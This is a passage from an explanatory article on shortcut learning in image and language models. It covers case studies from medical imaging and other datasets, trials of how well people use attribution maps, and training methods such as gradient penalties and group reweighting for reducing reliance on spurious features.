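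The network had a less conspicuous shortcut of its own. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips added to photographs to make them square. The network accepts only square images, so a program had filled out each photograph by copying the pixels at its border, which usually produced plain blue sky in pictures of aeroplanes. People had looked through the maps for all 20 classes of object without noticing the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues then used a program that groups similar maps, and it separated out a small cluster of aeroplane pictures with high scores along the top and bottom edges. Every other way of making the images square lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", and filling the strips with random pixels lowered it most.

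Both discoveries came mostly from attribution, since nobody had suspected the tags or borders. The edits then showed that these features changed the output. It is unknown how much accuracy the models would lose on other photographs. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) predicts that models of this kind "will certainly fail" in the real world, but four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have recognized many of those from something else, such as the hurdles at riding competitions. The network did not depend mainly on the borders either.

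### Which hospital took the X-ray

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The first sign of a problem was a drop in its AUC (here the chance of ranking an X-ray with pneumonia above one without), from 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions to 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

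The makeup of the dataset suggests why. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied about 80% of those without. If we pick one of each at random, there are three possibilities:

- In 73% of pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so ranking them by hospital gives the right order.
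- In 25% of pairs, both come from the same hospital, which counts as half right.
- In 2% of pairs, ranking by hospital gives the wrong order.

Predicting from the hospital alone, without examining the lungs, thus gives an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.25 / 2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for their test set.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two institutions. They mapped the image features that influenced its predictions, which included laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. Because this network was trained to recognize hospitals, the maps show features that a pneumonia network could use but don't establish that it used them.

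Zech and colleagues found stronger evidence by retraining the network. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of two institutions and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the institutions. When both have a rate of 5%, knowing the hospital does not help predict pneumonia, and ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC rises to 0.71 when the rates are 9% and 1%. The networks trained on unequal rates did better than the balanced one on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but not on X-rays from Indiana. The balanced network did about equally well on both sets of X-rays. However, only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so a moderate difference could have been missed.

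### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built their training data by taking X-rays of patients with the disease from one collection and X-rays of patients without it from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly, so a network could rely on that difference instead of signs of the disease.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. They combined 408 X-rays, mostly taken from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. They built a second dataset, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, from two collections in the region of Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same dataset. On the other dataset, the AUC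 was 0.76 for one group of networks and 0.70 for the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their apparent skill.

Such a drop could also have a cause other than a shortcut. X-rays chosen for publication probably show clear signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish X-rays were labelled using laboratory tests, and some of the patients who tested positive may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. It also remained when they tried simpler models.

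To find out what the networks used, the researchers made attribution maps by averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely check any of these for signs of COVID-19. In one pair of images, the researchers then swapped the laterality markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the patient without the disease. It stayed close to 99% for the patient with the disease, so the network evidently used other features too. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

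In another image, the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the COVID-19 X-rays. This also raised the estimated probability of COVID-19 far more than moving random patches did, though it stayed below 1%. These edits show that particular features can change the output, but a few images don't show how much of the overall accuracy each feature explains.

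DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a shortcut can work on outside data. Patients' positions differed in a similar way in both datasets, so a network that relied on position in one would keep some of its accuracy on the other. Networks could also recognize a patient's sex in both. Even the AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the networks detect the disease.

DeGrave's team had to rebuild the networks because researchers were sharing instructions for building their models instead of the trained models, DeGrave told Physics World in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published models directly. All three had an AUC above 0.93 on test data from COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, but did much worse on X-rays from other sources.

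Better data can prevent this drop. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later X-rays from the network's own hospitals and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. The score is much lower than the 0.99 that *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020) lists for several COVID-19 models, some of which used CT scans, but it held up on the outside data. A score much higher than others on the same hard task is a good reason to check where the examples of each class came from.

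### Surgical ink

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports how this affected a melanoma network with European approval as a medical device. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas and 107 harmless, with and without ink. They also cropped the marked photographs to show only the mole.

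| Photographs | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped to the mole | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Because the moles were the same, this comparison is much more direct than one between two hospitals. The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms because it pushed more benign moles above the fixed score at which the network reports a melanoma. The AUC fell only slightly because it depends on the order of the scores, and ink that raises every score by a similar amount leaves the order almost unchanged. Someone who looked only at the AUC could have missed the problem.

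Cropped photographs also produced fewer false alarms than photographs without ink, so the ink cannot be the only reason cropping helped. Something else in the surrounding skin may also have caused false alarms, or the network may do better when the mole fills the picture.

Gradient maps also highlighted the ink, but the paired photographs had already shown its effect. Neither method shows how the network came to rely on the ink. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common in the training images of melanomas, which is plausible if doctors mainly mark the moles they are worried about. Someone would have to count the marked moles in the more than 120,000 training images to confirm this.

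### A phrase picked up from maths problems

In all of these cases, the researchers started with a trained model. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, started with the training data. They studied Tulu-3, a language model that its developers made by training Llama-3.1-8B further on prompts with example responses. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 of these examples and passed them through a different language model with a sparse autoencoder. Its learned features served as labels for the text, such as "maths" or "list". They then looked for labels that occur together unusually often, using a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

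NPMI = log[p(a and b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a and b)

The NPMI of two labels is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose 10% of the prompts are maths problems with lists and 2% of the responses express hope, all of them in answer to such problems. The two labels then occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, and their NPMI is 0.59. Many pairs with high values are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers kept only pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings.

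One surprising pair linked maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt with hope in the response. When the researchers read the examples, they found maths problems whose answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The Tulu-3 developers had used another model to write these answers, and the format they required included the sentence. It is unclear whether they meant Tulu-3 to learn it.

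Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts that varied the suspected features. Tulu-3 tended to produce the sentence when a problem had several parts and a character in it, and sometimes did so even for programming questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from the same family without this training, never produced it. This makes the training examples a very likely cause, although retraining without them would be a more direct test. The case shows how a feature of the data can shape a model's behaviour, but the researchers report no loss of accuracy.

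Although the researchers used no attribution method, their result comes closer than the other cases to explaining what shaped the weights, because they started with a pattern in the training data and ended with a prediction about the model that they could check.

### What attribution contributed

The cases differ in what first pointed to the feature and in how the researchers confirmed it.

| Case | First clue | Confirmation | Measured effect |
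|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on horse pictures | Attribution maps | Removing and adding the tag | Wrong class for edited pictures |
| Borders of aeroplane pictures | Attribution maps, grouped by a program | Changing the borders | Lower score for "aeroplane" |
| Hospital and pneumonia | Outside test set and disease rates | Retraining with equal and unequal rates | AUC of 0.815 instead of 0.931 |
| Source of COVID-19 X-rays | Knowledge of the two sources | Outside test set and edited images | AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 instead of over 0.99 |
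| Ink on moles | Suspicion about ink | Photographs with and without ink | 58 false alarms instead of 17 |
| Tulu-3's phrase | Correlations in the training data | New prompts | Phrase appears in unrelated tasks |

Attribution provided the first clue only for the two faults in the PASCAL VOC models, in a study that Lapuschkin and colleagues had set up to demonstrate attribution. In the COVID-19 study, it narrowed a general suspicion about the data to particular features that the researchers could edit. Its advantage is that it can reveal a feature nobody had thought of, as the weights did for the lipstick detector that relied on eyes.

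A map cannot show whether a feature is a shortcut, however. High scores at the diaphragm look suspicious only to someone who knows how radiologists diagnose COVID-19. The outside test sets measured the drop in performance but did not identify the feature responsible, and the researchers had to choose a feature before they could edit it. In most of the cases, the decisive information was about how the dataset was made: which hospital each X-ray came from, how a program had prepared the images, or who had written the answers. An estate agent can often get such information before training a network by asking the branches how they keep their records.

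### How common the fault is

These six cases don't show how often networks rely on shortcuts. A developer who sees a good test score has little reason to look for a shortcut, so it can go unnoticed and unreported. Researchers also tend to examine datasets they already suspect. The pneumonia and COVID-19 cases overlap, since both studies used the NIH's X-rays.

A few studies also report negative results. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons of performance inside and outside the training hospitals and found a significant drop in three. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between X-rays with and without the disease. It found both differences in COVIDx and neither in the three datasets that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*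 calls shortcut learning a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found few clinically usable models. These findings suggest that the problem is common in medical imaging, but none of the studies drew a random sample of networks or datasets.

The known cases probably also overrepresent shortcuts that people can recognize. A tag, a letter or a patch of violet ink is obvious once a map highlights it, but a slight difference in contrast across the whole image has no specific location to highlight. SHAP also did worse on faint watermarks than on conspicuous ones in the tests with planted features. To estimate how common shortcuts are, researchers would have to randomly sample networks in use and test each one on data collected independently of its training set.

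## Trials with people who use attributions

A map that highlights violet ink or a copyright tag only helps if the person looking at it notices the highlight and draws the right conclusion. In the known shortcut cases, that person was usually a researcher who knew the method well. Other researchers have tested whether a wider range of people can use attributions for tasks such as rejecting a faulty network, finding errors in a dataset or predicting what a network will do.

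### Deciding whether to trust a network

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition programs. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the breed the network assigned to each, and attribution maps. The maps came from the gradient, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. Participants then rated whether the network was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

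One network was sound, another had random weights in its last layer, and a third had been trained on random labels. Participants clearly rejected the two faulty networks, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could see without an attribution map.

A fourth network had learned from photographs in which every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for Chihuahuas. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so participants were unlikely to spot the fault from wrong breed names. With gradient maps, this network's average rating was 2.35, compared with 3.88 for the sound network. With SmoothGrad, the averages were 1.98 and 3.77. With Integrated Gradients, however, participants rated the faulty network higher than the sound one, at 3.05 compared with 2.81.

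The maps may have helped in two of the three groups, but no group rated the networks without maps. Participants could also see without the maps that every beagle was standing in a canyon.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added a comparison group that saw only the predictions. About half of the trial's 200 participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, that the network might rely on a spurious signal.

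Besides SmoothGrad, they tried two other kinds of explanation. One showed the training examples that most influenced a prediction. The other, TCAV, measures how strongly an output depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, that the user specifies with example images. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
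|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't know what to look for. This conclusion depends on counting only a clear rejection as success. Without a warning, people with SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty network 3 and the sound one 4, while people without explanations rated both 4. The maps seem to have made people more cautious about the faulty network, but a rating of 3 would not necessarily stop anyone from selling it.

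*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, but its evidence comes from a measurement without users.

### Finding faults in a dataset

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists at a large technology company. The researchers gave 11 of them a table of census data from 1994, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and a tool for explaining the model.

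Five participants used SHAP with a model built from decision trees. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate function of each feature, so a person can plot each feature's contribution as a curve. Neither model was a neural network, but people read SHAP scores for a neural network in the same way.

The researchers tampered with four columns and asked participants a question about each, along with two questions that called for more general judgement. Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

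| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Each person noticed only one of the four faults in the columns on average, yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. The replaced ages produced a clear spike at 38 in the plots, but one participant accepted that 38-year-olds earn more and said this "makes sense". The two education columns pose the same problem as the duplicate garage columns. No group worked without a tool, so the study doesn't show whether people would have found more or fewer faults without one.

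Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated it just as ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness, and another 14.2% were neutral.

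Many participants misunderstood the scores. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant in an explanation of a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the ranking of features across the dataset. About half got it completely wrong, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the labels. Participants who used the GAM read their plots more accurately than those who used SHAP, and with less mental effort. The two models were about equally accurate, so for tabular data like this, choosing a model that is easier to read may help more than explaining a model that is hard to read.

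Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people had trouble finding the mistakes of a linear model of house prices, even when they could see its coefficients. According to Kaur and colleagues, the same experiment showed that too much detail can overwhelm people and lead them to follow a model when it is wrong. Some of the difficulty people have with attributions may therefore be unrelated to whether the scores are faithful.

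*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a 2019 trial that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

### Predicting what a network will do

A person who understands a network should be able to predict its outputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this as their test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Some participants saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw maps during the test, so a map could not reveal the answer.

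The researchers chose three tasks:

- A network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Half the predictions that participants saw were wrong, so knowing the animals was not enough.
- A network sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts cannot easily tell apart.
- A network trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Again, half the predictions shown were wrong.

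The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the network's output in the third test. Grad-CAM is a gradient method that marks broad regions of an image.

| Map shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Uninformative | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
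| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three tests, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped participants significantly with huskies and wolves, and the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped with leaves. No method helped with foxes. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that explanations helped people notice that a network classifying huskies and wolves relied on the background, but they asked people whether they trusted the network. The prediction test is stronger evidence because participants had to apply what they had learned.

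Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed in the fox task because they show which regions of an image a network uses, but not which properties of those regions matter. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether their length, shape or colour matters. Consistent with this, methods were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in the two classes. However, the tasks also differed in other ways, and three tasks are too few to separate the possible causes. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Fel (2024) concludes that attributions are enough to find biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

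Methods that did better in a deletion test were not more useful to people and, if anything, were slightly less useful. So a developer who chooses a method by its deletion score may end up with maps that are harder to use.

The uninformative maps came from a program that marks eye-catching parts of a picture without using the network. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Averaged over the three tests, accuracy with these maps was 5% lower than without maps for huskies and wolves and 6% lower for foxes, but 2% higher for leaves. Each group had only about 30 people, so two groups could easily differ by five percentage points by chance in a single test of seven images. The large drop for foxes in the third test suggests that misleading maps can do harm, but it is only one of nine comparisons.

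Adebayo and colleagues summarize a large trial in which Nguyen and colleagues found that attribution maps for images were no more effective at helping people than showing them the most similar training examples. An estate agent puzzled by a prediction could similarly look up comparable houses in the training set.

### Satisfaction and performance

Asking people whether an explanation helped is easier than testing whether it did. To see whether the two methods agree, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people in the United States choose the best age for imaginary people to start drawing a state pension. The participants did ten practice cases, then ten test cases without help.

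All participants saw the correct ages after each practice case. One third also received actionable explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should start later to get higher monthly payments. Another third received placebo explanations, which add nothing to the answer, for example that starting at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. The rest received no explanation.

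In the test, the average error was 2.52 years with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebos and 2.87 with none. The actionable group's error was statistically significantly lower than the placebo group's, but not than that of the group without explanations, although the actionable group did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the others. The placebo group, whose explanations were empty, did about as well as the group without explanations.

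People were equally satisfied with the program whether its explanations were actionable or placebos, and their satisfaction with it did not correlate significantly with their errors. But people who did well in the test were more satisfied with the practice session.

The researchers wrote these explanations themselves and made sure they matched the calculator used to produce the correct answers. Attribution scores aren't guaranteed to match the model they explain, and they usually don't give a reason in words. Accurate, plainly written advice produced only a modest gain, which suggests that we shouldn't expect too much from a coloured map of attribution scores.

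The result also makes surveys of opinion less convincing. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) surveyed 37 practitioners, who each judged six explanations of a language model that wrote or summarized code. The explanations came from FeatureSHAP, which highlights parts of the model's input according to their scores. The practitioners said whether the highlights matched their understanding and would support their decisions. Such answers can show whether people would want to use the tool, but not whether they would find more errors with it. And if a model relies on a shortcut, a correct explanation should not match the practitioner's understanding of the task.

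### Experts and beginners

Experience seems to make people more careful. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the model was reasonable, but the correlation was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in that confidence. One participant with only two months' experience was suspicious of the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in plots with rearranged names.

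Knowledge of the subject may matter as much. Adebayo and colleagues point out that their testers may have relied on the breed names because they already knew dogs, and that people might use the maps more on an unfamiliar task. The leaf trial fits this explanation, since the maps helped participants who knew little about leaves. None of these trials tested anyone like a radiologist examining a network for X-rays, who knows the subject well but may never have seen an attribution map. Sarpong and Commey write that tests with experts doing their real work are often the most relevant to decisions but remain rare.

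### Having a suspicion to check

One of the data scientists told Kaur and colleagues, "If I go in without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate" what the tool shows. With a hypothesis, the user knows which scores to look at. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing an input that contains the suspected signal and calculating the attribution for the class associated with that signal. For instance, an estate agent who suspects that the model relies on the branch number would look at the scores for "expensive" on houses from the branch that sells mostly expensive ones. A random selection of houses and outputs might not show the problem.

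When Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps without users, the maps highlighted a visible tag when the network relied on it. But they often highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it, so a map can also appear to support a mistaken suspicion. In the trial with people, a warning did not lower the median rating that SmoothGrad users gave the faulty network. The trials therefore give little direct support to the argument that attributions work best for checking a hypothesis, though the argument is plausible.

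The husky trial shows that people can sometimes notice a relevant feature without starting from a hypothesis. Nobody told the participants about the backgrounds, yet many could predict the network's mistakes after seeing 15 photographs with maps. The backgrounds were easy to notice, because every photograph has one and anyone can recognize snow. A tag that appears in a fifth of the pictures, or a slight blur, would be much easier to miss.

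Someone who already suspects a feature can also test it directly by changing it and running the network again. The participants in the dog, leaf and fox trials had no way to do this. In interviews described in *From Attribution to Action* (2026), practitioners could do something similar while working on two debugging tasks. They first used attributions alone, then activation steering, which let them change components inside the network and see how the prediction changed. Attributions always came first, so practice could partly explain any improvement in the second phase.

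Attributions are more useful before someone has a suspicion to test. For example, an estate agent with a table of 200 columns can use them to decide which columns to try changing first.

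## Attempts to improve results on a dataset

Suppose an estate agent's network sorts houses into expensive and cheap and gets 85% of the test cases right, and the agent wants a better result. Each possible change requires different knowledge:

| Change | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|
| Drop a column | How well a new network predicts without it |
| Add a column | What the misclassified houses have in common that no column records |
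| Transform a column | Whether a new network predicts better from, say, a house's age than from its year of construction |
| Correct entries or labels | Which records are wrong, and which of them affect the predictions |
| Collect or reweight examples | Which groups of houses the network gets wrong, and how rare they are in the training set |
| Constrain training | Which features the network ought to use or ignore |
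| Change the type of model or its settings | Which version does best on data kept aside for the comparison |

An attribution score describes the current network, but most of what the agent needs to know is about the records, the housing market, or a network that doesn't exist yet.

Some of the missing 15% may also be impossible to recover. If an expensive house and a cheap one have the same entry in every input column, no network can get both right. The agent can count such pairs without looking at the network. Only a new column or a corrected record will help with these houses.

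### Why a score doesn't settle whether to keep a column

A column that matters a lot in a few cases can have a small average score. Suppose a garage adds 20,000 euros to a house's price and half the houses have one, while a swimming pool adds 100,000 euros and 1 house in 100 has one. No other column helps predict whether a house has a garage or a pool. If a network has learned both effects exactly, with prices in thousands of euros, the average absolute SHAP value is 10 for garages and about 2 for pools. Yet deleting the garage column and retraining raises the mean squared error by 100, and doing the same with the pool column raises it by 99.

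An attribution method can also miss a feature completely. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, joined two unrelated datasets, so that each row held four measurements of an iris flower and 30 of a breast tumour, and both sets of measurements helped to predict the label. Their network classified 92% of test cases correctly, but only 81% after they removed the iris measurements from the test cases. LIME nevertheless found only one important feature, a tumour measurement. Someone who relied on LIME would have thought the iris columns safe to remove. (The researchers did not retrain the network for this comparison, so the drop shows what the network used, not what a new one would need.)

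A high score is also a poor reason to keep a column. Another column may contain the same information, as with the duplicate garage columns, or the high-scoring column may be a shortcut. To find out, the agent has to delete the column, retrain the network, and test it on houses like those it will be used on.

### Marking features the network should ignore

Deleting a shortcut is easy in a table but not in a set of images, where it can appear in a different place each time. Ross and colleagues instead added a penalty to the loss:

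loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (gradient for each marked feature)²

A person marks the features that should not matter in each example, and training penalizes the network for responding to them. The response is measured by the gradient of the summed log class probabilities with respect to the marked features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The researchers tested the penalty on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They placed a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network got 96% of test images right without the squares. With them, it got 99.6% of training images right but only 55% of test images. When the researchers marked the squares and applied the penalty, test accuracy returned to its original level.

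In a simpler task, where either of two rules gave the right answer, Ross and colleagues could switch the network from one rule to the other by marking about 1,000 examples, or as few as 50 if every training batch included marked ones. Choosing λ is harder. People normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but if that data contains the same shortcut, this favours a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend choosing λ so that the two parts of the loss are about equally large.

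They also tried training without any marks from a person. Their program trained a first network, marked the features with the largest gradients, and trained a second network to avoid them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network recovered the original accuracy. Someone still has to decide which network to use, and choosing by accuracy on images with the shortcut would favour the first.

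Black and colleagues proved that a network can rely on a feature whose gradient is almost always zero, so a gradient penalty could in principle fail to stop the network from using that feature. The recovered test accuracy shows that this did not happen with the digits. But the penalty did much worse in *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025), which compares it with a method that marks what the network should use.

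The method alternates between an ordinary training step and a step in which the network processes a copy of the image that shows only the marked part. In the second step, training adjusts an added layer so that the learned features of the full image become more like those of the copy. The table gives accuracy on test images without planted shortcuts. The foxes and cats are simple drawings that differ in head shape, and the birds are photographs of two species that differ in beak size.

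| Training set | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Marked parts to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 foxes and cats | 59.4% | 61.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| 60 birds | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats, with a planted shortcut | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |

Tao and Shokri suggest that the penalty often fails because its gradient and the gradient of the prediction error can pull the weights in opposite directions. Their task also differed from that of Ross and colleagues, who had tens of thousands of digits and marked the shortcut exactly, while they had few images and knew mainly which part was relevant. Tao and Shokri add that someone who already knows the shortcut would do better to remove it from the data.

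Tao and Shokri price a label at 1.2 cents and a marked region at 3.6 cents, and argue that buying both is more economical than buying more labels. Their figures support this only for small datasets. Fifty images with both cost $2.40 and give 75.0% accuracy. The same money would buy 200 images with labels alone, and even 300 give only 70.7%. But 500 images with both cost $24 and give 87.4%, while 1,500 with labels alone cost $18 and give 88.1%.

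An attribution map that highlights the right region may not show that such training has worked. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested several ways of training with regions marked by experts, including the gradient penalty. On medical images with a shortcut, these methods improved results on shifted data, in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label in the same way. But the networks whose maps best matched the experts' regions did not reliably do best on the shifted data.

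In a simpler task, the researchers trained a network on images in which they had scrambled everything outside the marked region. The network did well on the shifted test even though its maps still highlighted the misleading feature, so a developer relying on the maps would have rejected a good network.

### Giving rare groups more weight

Another approach is to change how much each example counts. In the earlier example of the two branches, a network could sort houses by the branch number alone, because branch 1 sold 90% of the expensive houses and 10% of the cheap ones. The agent can remove this correlation by giving each house the weight

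weight = share of houses with this label × share from this branch / share with both

If half the houses are expensive, the expensive ones from branch 1 make up 45% of all houses, and each gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45 = 0.56. The expensive ones from branch 2 make up only 5%, and each gets a weight of 5. In the weighted data, the branch number predicts the price class no better than chance.

Reweighting can lower the test score. Suppose the reweighted network ignores the branch and gets 85% of the houses right in every group. On the original test set, it does worse than the network that looks only at the branch number, which gets 90%. If each branch later sells equal numbers of expensive and cheap houses, the reweighted network still gets 85%, while the branch-only network drops to 50%. So the agent with the 85% network may already have the better one.

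Researchers often study this trade-off with Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the bird matches the background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an ordinary network on this dataset and measured its accuracy separately for the four combinations of bird and background. The network got 73.8% right in the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network got at least 93.7% right for each type of bird.

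The network had therefore learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer relied too much on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced that layer with one trained on a small dataset in which all four groups were equally common, and left the other weights unchanged. They did the same for three other datasets: CelebA (hair colour in photographs of celebrities), MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another) and CivilComments (whether a comment is toxic). The average accuracies in the table are weighted by how common each group is in the training data.

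| Dataset | Shortcut | Average accuracy, before → after | Worst group, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 98.1% → 94.2% | 74.9% → 92.9% |
| CelebA | Gender | 95.3% → 91.3% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Words such as "no" and "never" | 82.8% → 82.1% | 65.9% → 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of groups such as women or Muslims | 92.1% → 87.2% | 55.6% → 70.1% |

In all four datasets, average accuracy fell while accuracy on the worst group rose. Whether this is an improvement depends on where people will use the network. If water birds nearly always appear on water there too, the original network makes fewer mistakes.

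Simpler methods did almost as well. Training on a random subset of Waterbirds with equal groups gave 89.1% accuracy on the worst group, even though such a subset has at most 224 images because the smallest group has only 56. Group DRO, which gives more weight during training to whichever group is doing worst, reached 91.4%. None of these methods uses attributions, but all require someone to name the shortcut and record which examples contain it.

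Retraining the last layer can't restore information that earlier layers have discarded, so Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, trained the new classifier on learned features from all layers. This significantly improved accuracy for the worst group on several datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues also met this limit when they tried to make an ImageNet network rely more on shape than on texture. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised the share to 81.4%.

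### Removing concepts and retraining

Labelling every example by its shortcut is laborious. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses a network that can do much of this labelling. A concept bottleneck model first scores a set of concepts that people can recognize, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", and then predicts the label from these scores, usually with a simple linear layer. A person can look through the concepts and remove those that should not affect the prediction.

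Six people did this for two models trained on Waterbirds. The concepts are words in Post-hoc CBM and typical patches of the training images in PIP-Net.

| Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, average | Post-hoc CBM, worst group | PIP-Net, average | PIP-Net, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.5% | 25.8% | 92.3% | 71.9% |
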